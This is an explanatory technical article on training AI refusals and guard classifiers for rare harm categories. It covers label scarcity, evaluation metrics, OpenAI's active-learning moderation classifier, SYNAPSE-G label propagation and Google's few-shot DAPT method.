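# Adapting Safety Refusals to Rare Harm Categories with Few Labelled Examples

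## Rare harm categories, refusals and why labels are scarce

A safety refusal is when an AI system declines a request because answering it could cause harm. Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT to refuse, and many also run a separate classifier to detect harmful requests or answers. Both learn from labelled examples, which are requests or answers that a person or another model has marked as harmful or acceptable, usually along with the kind of harm. A harm category is a kind of harm named in a developer's policy, such as fraud or hate speech. A developer may have thousands of labelled examples for a common category. A category is rare if it has only a few, regardless of how often the harm itself occurs. Adapting refusals to a rare category means getting the system to decline the right requests despite having so few examples.

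The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a language model from the AI company Reflection, defines the category of radiological and nuclear weapons as content that materially helps someone obtain or process radioactive material for harm, design or deploy a weapon, or turn medical and industrial radiation sources to malicious use. A developer might have five real requests that a specialist has placed in this category, four about enriching uranium and one about a hospital's radiation source. These would leave most of the definition uncovered. They would also include no similar but harmless requests, such as a student's question about chain reactions or a radiographer's about disposing of old equipment, so a system that refused everything to do with radiation would get all five right. If the developer trained on all five, none would remain for testing the result.

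### Where a refusal comes from

Refusal training changes the chat model itself. It is a form of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Each example pairs a request with the answer the developer wants, and for a harmful request that answer is a refusal. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write fine-tuning as a search for a change Δθ to the model's parameters θ:

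minimise over Δθ: Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here sᵢ is the developer's standing instruction to the model, uᵢ is the user's request and aᵢ is the wanted answer. Training changes the model in small steps to make the wanted answers more probable. With five examples the sum has five terms, and many different changes will fit all five, including one that makes the model refuse every question about radiation.

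Parameter-efficient fine-tuning leaves most of θ unchanged and trains a small number of parameters. In LoRA, a common version, the developer freezes a weight matrix and trains a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices of width 16, this means training 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Training then takes far fewer computing resources, but the developer still lacks information about where the category ends.

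Current refusal training has more stages than the formula suggests. Reflection gave a model its safety policy together with a request and sampled several reasoned answers. A judge model removed answers that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones, and another model rewrote the reasoning in the remaining answers so that it no longer recited the policy. Reflection then fine-tuned a dedicated copy of its model on the results without showing it the policy. Reinforcement learning followed, in which a judge model rewarded refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. Finally, Reflection merged that copy's behaviour into Beam.

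Models can now also be trained to answer as fully as policy allows instead of refusing outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 this way. The reward is the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. A polite refusal that points to a safe alternative can still get a good reward.

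A guard classifier is a model, separate from the chat model, that labels a request or an answer as harmful so that the surrounding system can block it or substitute a refusal. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *POLY-GUARD* that guards are easier to adapt, because a developer can fine-tune a small guard quickly when a policy changes, while retraining a large chat model takes a lot of data, computing power and time. But a plain block is cruder than a partial answer, and anyone running an open-weight model, whose parameters are free for anyone to download, can leave the guard out.

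Results for a guard may not hold for a chat model, or the reverse. Testers can compare a guard's label with the correct label, but they have to judge whether a chat model's text helps with the harm. The chat model may already refuse requests in a category for which the guard has no examples, or it may discuss the subject fluently but fail to refuse. The guard and the chat model can also fail on the same requests. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that guards catch requests more often when the chat model refuses them than when it answers them. If five examples repair a guard, that is therefore weak evidence that the same five would repair the chat model.

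### How developers divide up harm

There is no standard list of harm categories. Qi and colleagues built a test set, HEx-PHI, from the uses prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's policies. It has 11 categories with 30 requests in each. *BeaverTails* (2023), a large public dataset of questions and answers, has 14 categories. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) used 19 for its sibling dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) has 314 specific categories taken from 8 government frameworks and 16 company policies. It groups these into 45 broader categories, then 16, then 4. Kang and colleagues extracted more than 400 categories from over 150 policy documents.

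Whether a harm category counts as rare depends partly on how many categories a developer uses and where the boundaries fall. Ten thousand examples spread evenly over 11 categories give about 900 each, while 314 categories would get about 32 each. *BELLS-O* (2026), a test of guards whose taxonomy draws on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats into one category. Reflection's tests, which have 15 categories, divide the same threats into three. The five nuclear requests would be grouped with other requests under the first scheme and have their own category under the second, though merging the categories would add no knowledge of nuclear weapons.

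Raw label counts can also overstate how much data a dataset contains. *BeaverTails* has 333,963 labelled question-answer pairs, but these cover 99,734 distinct pairs and only 16,851 distinct prompts, since several people labelled each pair. The labellers agreed on whether a pair was safe about 82% of the time. Mistaken labels do more damage in small categories than in large ones, since one mistake in a category of five examples affects a fifth of the data.

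### How uneven the data are

Some of the unevenness comes from what users ask. Yuan and colleagues tested OpenAI's models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts sampled from ChatGPT traffic. Illicit behaviour made up 67.13% of them, hate 13.65%, sensitive information 9.81% and erotic content 9.41%. These are shares of a test sample, and OpenAI's training mixture may differ. The illicit category also covers ordinary crime, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, so its size doesn't show how many weapons requests it contains. The team used a further set of 620 prompts for biological risks.

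Safety data of any kind can be a small part of training. It made up 1.6% of the fine-tuning examples for Reflection's dedicated safety copy, and safety tasks had a 5% weight in that copy's reinforcement learning. If the 1.6% were spread evenly over Reflection's 15 test categories, each category would have about 0.1% of the examples.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) give the clearest figures for refusal training itself in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They cleaned two public datasets down to 10,931 pairs of safe and unsafe answers and had a language model sort the prompts by harm category. Hate, harassment and violence made up 27.4% of the training prompts, and illegal activity 26.1%. Fraud made up 2.5%, malware and cyberattacks 2.1%, and child sexual abuse 0.9%, or roughly a hundred prompts. They then trained three models, whose built-in refusals others had already removed, to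 prefer the safe answer in each pair. On other benchmarks, the models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of requests in categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data, compared with 16.5% in the rest.

The number of training examples may not fully explain that gap. Illegal activity made up a quarter of the training data but still drew 21.6% harmful answers, more than adult sexual content, which made up 2.1%. Some categories are harder to judge. Political campaigning and unqualified professional advice both exceeded 40%, and a sensible person might answer many such requests. Child sexual abuse, the smallest category, drew no harmful answers. Refusals learned from other categories may have carried over, or the earlier removal of the models' refusals may have left this one partly intact. The result fits both explanations, so it is unclear whether a hundred examples taught the models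 anything new. The order of the examples also mattered, since presenting the same data from easy to hard cut the 29.7% rate to 7.5%.

Developers of guards face the same imbalance. Even a large dataset can have far fewer examples of a single harm category than safe examples. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) lists 14,774 training items for privacy violations in *BeaverTails*, against 134,185 safe ones. *DT-Guard* (2026) trains a guard on 811,897 samples and uses sampling by category to stop frequent risks from crowding out "sparse but deployment-critical categories". Rebalancing can only redistribute the examples a developer already has, and training on one category can also lower performance on another, an effect known as interference.

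### Why labels run short

Labels can be scarce for several reasons. In the simplest case, users seldom attempt the misuse. The developer's logs probably contain examples, but the developer has to find them among millions of ordinary conversations.

When a harm category is new, the logs may contain no examples of it. Criminals might invent a scam around a new payment service, or a company might prohibit something it used to allow. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* that policies on harmful images differ between organisations and keep changing, and that a classifier with a fixed set of categories needs retraining each time someone adds one. Old examples may also carry the wrong label under the new policy.

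Secrecy and law cause some shortages that developers cannot fix by searching for more examples. Governments classify details of nuclear weapon design, so most of a developer's staff are not allowed to see real examples or share them with labellers. Possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime in most countries, so a company cannot simply collect them to train a classifier. Privacy rules, or a developer's own promises to customers, may also prevent it from keeping the conversations in which a rare misuse appeared.

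In other categories, examples are available but qualified labellers are not. A layperson can usually recognise a racial slur, but it takes a specialist to judge whether a laboratory protocol would work, and so whether an answer gives real help towards a weapon. Specialists also know only narrow fields. Reflection gives a human expert score of 21.1% on the 107 text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which cover practical laboratory problems. Partly correct selections earned no credit. Beam scored 52% on the same questions, which suggests that a model could help with some of this labelling, though knowing virology is a different skill from applying a safety policy.

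Researchers usually simulate scarcity. They remove a common category, called the held-out category, from training or cut it down to a few examples, then measure how well a method handles it. Learning the category from a few examples is called few-shot learning, and learning it from none is called zero-shot learning. Simulation leaves plenty of labelled examples for testing, but it makes the task easier than real scarcity does. A language model that has never seen a labelled example of fraud has still been trained on a lot of text about fraud, but it may have seen little about a scam invented last week.

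### Accuracy and what it hides

The usual measure of a classifier, the share of items it labels correctly, is nearly useless for a rare category. The invented figures below are for a guard that sorts 10,000 requests into four groups.

| Category | Requests | Labelled correctly | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless | 9,000 | 8,910 | 98.7% | 99.0% | 0.989 |
| Fraud | 600 | 540 | 91.5% | 90.0% | 0.908 |
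| Hate speech | 380 | 342 | 89.5% | 90.0% | 0.898 |
| Nuclear weapons | 20 | 1 | 100% | 5.0% | 0.095 |

The guard's overall accuracy is 97.93%, even though it missed 19 of the 20 nuclear requests. Missing the last one too would have lowered accuracy only to 97.92%.

Recall is the share of a category's true members that the classifier finds, here 1 in 20 for nuclear weapons. Precision is the share of items labelled as a category that belong to it. The guard applied the nuclear label only once, correctly, so its precision is perfect but means little. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays low if either is low. Macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over categories, so a category with 20 requests counts as much as one with 600. Over the three harm categories in the table, macro F1 is 0.63, which makes the poor recall on nuclear weapons much easier to notice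 than 97.93% does.

Real guards can be just as uneven. Kang and colleagues tested 19 of them across eight domains. Meta's Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 83.5 out of 100 on cybersecurity and 5.3 on material based on the EU's AI Act. Part of that gap is presumably because the guard's designers didn't have those rules in mind, and the same is true of any guard facing a new category.

Many guards produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks. AUC summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. A high AUC does not guarantee good recall at the threshold a product uses. AUC can also measure how well a classifier separates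 any two groups. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell their training prompts from those of AdvBench, one of their test sets, and its AUC was 0.998, compared with 0.503 on two halves of the training data. The AdvBench prompts thus looked quite unlike the training prompts, which is another reason not to blame every harmful answer on categories with few training examples.

Over-refusal, the opposite error, means refusing or blocking an acceptable request. For a guard, testers measure it as the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the guard flags. In the table, that rate is 90 out of 9,000, or 1%. Where harmful requests are very rare, even a 1% rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. The measured rate of over-refusal depends heavily on which harmless requests the testers pick. Beam refused 2.3% of a sample of ordinary user prompts. On Reflection's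 safety tests, it complied with 87.7% of the clearly harmless requests but only 70.8% of those that were permissible but close to the line. Pushing for more refusals tends to increase over-refusal. During reinforcement learning, the safety copy's refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%.

All these measures become coarse when the test set is tiny. Each request moves recall by five percentage points in a test set of 20, and by twenty points in a test set of five. If the developer saves the five nuclear requests for testing, a guard whose true recall is only 55% would still catch all five about one time in twenty.

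## OpenAI's moderation classifier: finding rare examples to label

If a rare harm appears in a developer's traffic, the developer can search for real examples and pay people to label them. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI did this in 2022 for its moderation classifier, a guard that scores text for several kinds of harm. In a sample of user prompts, only 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. The project did not change which requests any chat model itself refuses.

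### Definitions and first data

The team first defined five broad categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The classifier scores these and three severe subcategories (sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence). The definitions also gave labellers a boundary to work from by describing acceptable content close to the line, such as sex education or hate speech quoted in a commentary.

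Public datasets supplied some of the first examples, but few covered self-harm or extremely graphic violence, so the team used GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, to write some. The team randomly filled in a prompt template with the kind of self-harm, the narrator, the type of text and a word to include. For example, it asked GPT-3 for a forum post narrated by a teenage friend, containing the word "camera" but not the phrase "self-harm". Excluding the phrase presumably kept the classifier from learning to detect the phrase instead of the subject.

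The team took a small pretrained GPT model and replaced its output layer with eight small networks, one per category. Each network turns the model's internal representation of a text into a single score. Separate networks caused less interference between categories than one shared network with eight outputs.

### Choosing what people label

Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests belongs to a category. To find 50 examples by reading requests at random, labellers would have to read about 500,000. At 30 seconds each, that would take roughly 4,200 hours, or two years of full-time work for one person, and nearly all the requests they labelled would fall outside the category. A batch of 2,000 random requests would contain 0.2 examples on average, and about 82% of such batches would contain none.

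Active learning uses the current classifier to decide which items people should label next. The developer trains a classifier, uses it to score a large pool of unlabelled traffic, sends a selection to labellers, retrains on the enlarged dataset and repeats. Markov and colleagues masked personal information in a random pool of traffic, then used three rules at once to select items from it.

Under the first rule, OpenAI picked some items at random to keep part of the training data similar to real traffic. This is the only rule that doesn't use the classifier's scores.

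The second rule picks at random from items that score above a threshold for a category. Even a crude classifier can help a lot. In 500,000 requests with 50 real examples, a classifier that catches half of the examples and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would flag 25 examples and about 5,000 other requests. Labellers reading only flagged requests would find one example in about 200, instead of one in 10,000 if they read requests at random. This rule could not select the other 25 examples.

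The third rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the items whose scores are closest to 0.5, where labels should most improve the decision boundary. It can work badly for rare categories. *GALAXY* (2022), which proposes a graph-based alternative, notes that when classes are extremely imbalanced, uncertainty sampling mostly selects items from the dominant class.

Finally, the team pooled the selections and weighted groups of items by the square root of their size, so a group with 100 times as many items as another got only ten times the weight. This kept the selection more varied.

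To test the strategy, the team trained a classifier on 6,000 public examples, then ran three rounds of selection. In each round, the team scored 500,000 items of traffic and sent about 2,000 to labellers. It ran the procedure once with active learning and once with random sampling.

| Category | Share of random sample | Share of active-learning sample | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
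| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |

In every category, active learning found at least ten times as many examples and produced classifiers that improved more. But the largest ratio, for hateful threats, is based on very few examples. If the percentages cover all three rounds, or about 6,000 items per strategy, random sampling found about two hateful threats and active learning about 40. If random sampling had found one more, the ratio would have been about 13, and if it had found one fewer, about 40. Even 40 examples is a small number from 6,000 labels. Some subcategories still had so little data after several rounds that the team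 prompted a language model with the existing examples to generate similar ones, then sent those to labellers.

### What synthetic data and domain-adversarial training added

Public datasets had another weakness. They contained mostly short texts from places like Twitter and Wikipedia, while OpenAI's traffic contained much longer prompts. Domain-adversarial training tries to make a classifier ignore such differences. A second network, the critic, learns to give public texts and production texts different average outputs. The main model learns to classify the labelled texts while producing representations that make the critic's two averages similar:

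minimise { classification loss + λ × max over critics | average output on public texts − average output on production texts | }

The team set λ to 0.01. The production texts in the second term need no labels, so the team could use 100,000 unlabelled ones.

It measured the results by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores about the category's share of the test set, so false alarms count much more than they do in AUC. In the table, "adv." means adversarial training, and each step adds to the previous step's data.

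| Category | Public data | Public, adv. | + synthetic | + synthetic, adv. | + labelled traffic | + labelled traffic, adv. |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.086 | 0.296 | 0.621 | 0.632 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.453 | 0.093 | 0.507 | 0.443 | 0.533 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.643 | 0.570 | 0.577 | 0.851 | 0.854 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.551 | 0.476 | 0.843 | 0.818 |

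Adversarial training helped most when the team had no labelled traffic. When the team had enough labelled traffic, adversarial training could slightly lower performance on a category with many examples, such as hate. The 69,000 synthetic examples came from templates aimed at hate, such as "[subject] is selfish", filled in with either a demographic group or an object like a blanket. They improved scores for hate, barely changed them for self-harm and lowered them for graphic violence. In a separate experiment, the team generated twice as many synthetic examples as it had labelled ones and labelled them automatically according to the prompt, but adding them lowered performance.

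The 60,000 labelled items of real traffic improved the self-harm score most, raising it from 0.086 to 0.621. The pretrained model had surely read about self-harm, but that knowledge and 90,000 public examples had not been enough, so the labels did teach the guard something. However, the labelled examples were not few. At the 1.85% rate in the earlier experiment, 60,000 items would include about 1,100 examples of self-harm. Active learning made the category less rare among the labelled items, which a developer cannot do if its logs contain no examples or if it may not read them.

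OpenAI still trains its moderation model this way, according to *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). The model has 13 categories, and its training data combine real traffic, active learning, expert labels and targeted synthetic examples. On a public test set, the model's AUPRC ranges from 0.950 for sexual content to 0.637 for threatening harassment.

A general language model can now replace the first classifier. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google prompted one with a definition of clickbait and had it label advertisements. Google then grouped similar ads and looked for close pairs with opposite labels. Experts labelled these pairs, and Google fine-tuned a model on their labels. With 250 to 450 expert labels, a model of 3.25 billion parameters agreed with experts more than one trained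 on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.36 to 0.56 on an easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on a harder one. A model of 1.8 billion parameters barely improved. The two training sets differed in both the choice of examples and the quality of the labels, so the comparison does not show how much the choice alone contributed.

### SYNAPSE-G: starting from synthetic examples

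*SYNAPSE-G* takes on the case in which a developer has plenty of unlabelled traffic but no labelled examples of the category. A language model writes some, but Tavakkol, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SYNAPSE-G*, use them mainly as starting points for finding real ones. (Anthropic's weapons classifiers, by contrast, rely on synthetic data as their main training material.)

The method first turns every text, real or synthetic, into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It links texts with similar embeddings to form a graph. Synthetic examples start with a score of 1, and the method then repeatedly replaces each unlabelled text's score with the average of its neighbours' scores:

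yᵢ ← (1 / dᵢ) × Σⱼ yⱼ, summed over the dᵢ neighbours of text i

After each step it resets the labelled texts to their correct values. If a comment has four neighbours, one a synthetic example and the other three at 0, it gets a score of 0.25. In the next step some of that score passes to the comment's other neighbours. This process, called label propagation, can raise the scores of real examples that do not closely resemble any synthetic one.

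People or a language model then label the K highest-scoring texts, and the method adds these labels to the graph for the next round. It sets K = K₀ / p, where p is the share of the previous batch that belonged to the category. If K₀ is 100 and half of the previous batch belonged to the category, the next batch has 200 texts, which should yield about 100 new examples.

Tavakkol and colleagues tried this on 39,565 social media comments, of which 2,598 targeted transgender people. Starting from 19 synthetic examples, they found 28.6% of the 2,598 by labelling 2.4% of the comments, and 40.8% by labelling 5%. They found about 740 in the first 950 comments they labelled, where random sampling would have found about 62. They found only about 320 more in the next 1,030.

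The test was easier than most real cases. The category made up 6.5% of the data, and a comment counted if any annotator had marked it as targeting transgender people, with no minimum score for hatefulness. The method may therefore have been finding comments about transgender people more than hateful ones. A simple classifier retrained each round also found more examples when it could score all the comments. Scoring ready-made embeddings this way takes little compute compared with most other steps, although the paper describes it as computationally intensive.

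The choice of synthetic examples also affects recall and precision. In a simplified version of the graph, let p now be the share of synthetic examples that truly belong to the category, and d the number of neighbours per text. Let q₁ be the chance that a text next to one valid example belongs to the category, and q₂ the chance for a text next to two. Expected recall rises with p and with the variety of the examples. But more variety lowers precision when p exceeds (2q₁ − q₂) / (1 + (q₂ − q₁)d). For d = 10, q₁ = 0.3 and q₂ = 0.51, this threshold is about 3%, so more variety would nearly always waste some labels. In an experiment on film reviews, however, more varied examples improved precision as well.

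Google has used the method to check content against a large number of abuse policies, many of which had almost no labelled examples. It could build the graph of real content once and reuse it with new synthetic examples for each policy. Tavakkol and colleagues give no accuracy figures for this use. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related Google system for search advertising, which spread labels from ads that people had marked as offensive. The full system cut offensive pairings of searches and ads by more than 80%, but it also used a much stronger new model to train the deployed classifier, so it is unknown how much of the reduction came from the graph.

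### Forms of harm that the search misses

All these searches favour content that resembles what the developer already has. In SYNAPSE-G, a cluster of real examples with no path to a positive example keeps a score of zero. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested the same problem in active learning, using a corpus in which 1.34% of comments were hate speech against a religious group. Their starting set had 50 such comments, all targeting Muslims, and 50 from outside the category. Each strategy then selected 1,000 more comments to label over ten rounds.

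Averaged over 25 runs, a classifier trained with random sampling caught 17% of hate speech against other religions, compared with 2% for one trained with uncertainty sampling. Uncertainty sampling added 69 hateful comments to the training data, whereas random sampling would add around ten. Yet its classifier did worse even on hate speech against Muslims, catching 10% compared with 49% for random sampling. Finding many harmful examples, as OpenAI's method did, therefore does not guarantee a better guard, although OpenAI's classifiers did improve.

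Discriminative active learning did much better, with 55% recall on the other religions. It trains a second classifier to tell labelled from unlabelled comments, then selects the comments that least resemble those already labelled, whatever their score for hate. But precision was below 0.2 for every strategy, so more than four in five flags were wrong. The starting set mattered much less in a test on news articles. When it included world news but no sports, all eight active-learning strategies still produced classifiers that caught 86–91% of the sports articles. Silcock and Löwe tested only one small language model, and a larger one might detect the missing kinds of hate speech more easily.

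People can also search for examples themselves. Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, studied categories of web pages that advertisers wanted to avoid, some of which made up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million pages. Directed search clearly beat active learning when the imbalance was extreme. But Attenberg and Provost simulated the search by drawing at random from pages already known to belong to the category. Real searchers use keywords and their own ideas of the harm, so they are likely to miss unfamiliar forms of it.

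OpenAI's random selections offer some protection, but a new form of harm found in 1 in 10,000 items would appear in only about 18% of random batches of 2,000. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise used at Pinterest, which samples each item in proportion to its views × (risk score + ε). The small positive number ε gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection. With equal views and ε = 0.001, an item scoring 0.9 is about 82 times as likely to be sampled as one scoring 0.01. When Pinterest estimates how common violations are, it corrects for this by giving the less likely item about 82 times the weight.

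A language model labels Pinterest's samples at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. At that price, a developer might use a model to label all 500,000 requests in the earlier example. Even a 0.1% false positive rate would produce about 500 false alarms alongside at most 50 real examples. People could check the 550 or so flagged requests in a few hours, but they would never see a form of harm that the model had labelled harmless.

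## Google's five-example classifier: borrowing data from related categories

Searching for rare examples only works if the traffic contains more of them. A developer that has five examples and can't get more can borrow labelled data from the categories it already covers. *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Balashankar, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers at Google did this for a guard classifier. They called the method DAPT because it combines data augmentation (adding training examples) with prompt tuning. PaLM, the language model they used, is long out of date, and developers of newer guards borrow differently but still face the same problem.

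### The problem and the method

Suppose a developer has n safety rules, r₁ to rₙ, with plenty of labelled examples for each, and a classifier f trained on them. A new rule rₙ₊₁ then appears with only k examples, here five. The developer wants a classifier f′ that does better than f on the new rule:

Aₙ₊₁(f′) > Aₙ₊₁(f)

A is a measure such as F1 or AUC, calculated only on the test items for the new rule. The five examples are drawn at random. In many few-shot experiments researchers pick clear examples by hand, but a safety team has to work with whatever its users, or the people it pays to attack the system, produce.

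DAPT starts from a copy of PaLM fine-tuned on the existing rules. It searches the training data for those rules, retrieves the 100 examples most similar to the new five, and trains on all 105. The researchers tried three ways of measuring similarity:

- Cosine similarity compares the words in two texts, ignoring common ones such as "the". Two texts with four different words each, two of them shared, score 2 ÷ (√4 × √4) = 0.5.
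- ReCross compares sentence embeddings, so texts can match without sharing words.
- Contextual data augmentation looks for old sentences whose context resembles that of the distinctive part of a new sentence.

One test used a dataset of moral judgements. A new example described a man whose snoring threatened to drive his wife out of the marriage, and asked how bad it is to stop someone from sleeping. Cosine similarity retrieved examples about a wife in love with another woman and a man afraid to leave an abusive marriage. These resemble the new example more in wording, such as "wife" and "marriage", than in moral principle. It also retrieved two examples about a husband who became threatening when drunk. In one, threatening a partner was bad, and in the other, calling the police was good. Such a pair could be useful because it shows similar words on both sides of the boundary between good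 and bad.

### Why DAPT trains so few parameters

Prompt tuning leaves the whole language model unchanged. It places a short series of vectors in front of the input, where a written instruction would go, and training adjusts only those vectors. DAPT used 50 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, or 51,200 parameters, which is less than a millionth of PaLM's 62 billion. (Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*, give the width of this PaLM model's vectors as 8,192, which would make the total 409,600. That is still a tiny share.)

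If all 62 billion parameters could change, the model might simply learn that "marriage" usually goes with "bad". Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) argue in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* that freezing the model makes it harder to memorise such cues. They trained models to answer questions about Wikipedia articles and tested them on other material. On textbook questions, prompt tuning had an F1 of 66.8 out of 100, compared with 54.3 for full fine-tuning. On five other datasets, the two methods scored within two points of each other, so the advantage is not general.

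Prompt tuning still needs more than five examples. Mozes and colleagues found that about 80 were enough for PaLM. On a set of offensive remarks written to fool a classifier, PaLM scored an F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.67 for an older model trained on 24,000 examples. A smaller model with 11 billion parameters scored 0.18 with 80 examples and 0.91 with 2,000. DAPT's 100 borrowed examples make the training set large enough for prompt tuning.

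With thousands of examples, the choice of which weights to train matters less. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained 400-million-parameter guard models on 29,095 prompts. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by two to three percentage points. On one of their two architectures, they tuned both methods' learning rates with the same search, and the gap closed. But they didn't test training sets as small as DAPT's.

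### What the tests found

For each of two tasks, Balashankar and colleagues held out one rule at a time, trained the base classifier on the others, and gave it five examples of the held-out rule. Social Chemistry asks for a moral judgement on a five-point scale from very bad to very good, and its five rules are moral themes such as harm, fairness and betrayal. The toxicity task asks whether a Wikipedia comment is toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting or hateful towards a group. The table gives averages over the five held-out rules, with cosine similarity as the measure for borrowing data.

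| Training for the new rule | Social Chemistry (F1, %) | Toxicity (AUC) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 22.9 | 0.73 |
| 5 examples, prompt tuning | 23.4 | 0.77 |
| 5 examples, LoRA | 25.4 | 0.79 |
| 5 + 100 random old examples, prompt tuning | 24.2 | not reported |
| 5 + 100 similar old examples, full fine-tuning | 31.5 | 0.82 |
| 5 + 100 similar old examples, prompt tuning (DAPT) | 37.4 | 0.89 |

On Social Chemistry, adding 100 random examples to the original five raised the score by less than one point, while adding 100 similar ones raised it by 14, so similarity mattered much more than quantity. Simple word matching did as well as ReCross. Borrowing ten examples gave an average of 26.9, and going from 100 to 1,000 added half a point. The toxicity results have no random control, so we can't tell how much similarity contributed there.

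DAPT's scores are still low. Its F1 stayed below 40% on every Social Chemistry rule, while a classifier trained on full data for all five rules reached 53.2%, so DAPT closed just under half of the gap. The paper also overstates how badly the alternatives did when it reports that no method using only the five examples improved on the base classifier. In its own toxicity results, prompt tuning raised AUC from 0.72 to 0.80 for toxic comments and from 0.71 to 0.76 for threats.

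Balashankar and colleagues also deliberately chose unhelpful examples. With the five examples closest to the old rules, prompt tuning alone averaged 14.5 on Social Chemistry, well below the untouched base classifier's 22.9. With borrowing, the average was 34.0. The paper describes DAPT as performing equally well in such cases, which overstates the result, but borrowing did prevent most of the loss from unhelpful examples.

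It is less clear that DAPT taught the classifier a new category. The base classifier had already been trained on the 100 borrowed examples, so they may mostly have made it apply the relevant part of that training. A control with the 100 borrowed examples but without the five would have helped to settle this. If it had scored about 37, the five examples would have mattered only for finding the other 100.

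### How new the toxicity categories were

The toxicity categories overlap heavily. Across comments, the toxic and obscene labels have a correlation of 0.68, and obscene and insult 0.74. So a classifier trained without any comments labelled obscene has still been trained on a lot of similar abuse under other labels. Balashankar and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that DAPT also worked for threats, whose correlation with the other labels is only 0.12 to 0.16.

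That correlation is low mostly because threats are rare. Of the 159,000 comments in the training data, about 400 are threats and 15,200 are toxic. Even if every threat were also toxic, the correlation between the two labels would be only about 0.15 or 0.16, which is what the paper reports, so nearly all the threats must also be toxic comments. The same calculation for group hatred gives a maximum of about 0.29, and the reported figure is 0.27.

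This makes a high AUC easier to get than it seems. A classifier could rank every toxic comment above every other comment without being able to tell a threat from an insult. If toxic comments made up a tenth of the test set and included all the threats, its AUC on threats would be about 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, which is higher than DAPT's best result on threats, 0.91. DAPT could therefore have achieved its toxicity scores by getting better at detecting abuse in general, while learning little about threats in particular. The scores are also oddly high, since the base classifier had an AUC of only 0.81 on the rules for which it had full training data.

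### Hangya and Fraser: borrowing whole datasets

Hangya and Fraser (2024), in *How to Solve Few-Shot Abusive Content Detection*, borrowed entire datasets from other research teams. Such datasets define their labels differently. Two of them use the label "offensive", for example, but only one applies it to swearing. Earlier researchers often relabelled old data by hand to fit a new task, which takes expertise and must be repeated when the task changes.

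Hangya and Fraser first trained a small multilingual model on nine English datasets covering hate speech, misogyny, racism and other abuse, keeping each dataset's original labels. For most datasets, they added "It was" and a blank after each text, and the model learned to fill the blank with a word that stood for the correct label. Each dataset had its own list of permitted words, so they didn't have to reconcile the datasets' definitions. They then continued training on four examples per label from the new dataset.

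Hangya and Fraser tested this on 13 datasets in six languages. Compared with training on the few new examples alone, it raised average macro F1 from 27.6% to 33.1% on the six datasets with finer labels and from 53.9% to 60.0% on the seven with two labels each. When they instead mixed the new examples with the old datasets in a single training stage, the averages were 16.4% and 50.8%, worse than without any borrowing, because the old data outweighed the new. Old labels with no counterpart in the new dataset were often useful, and removing them lowered the average from 47.6% to 43.3% on the 12 datasets where borrowing had helped.

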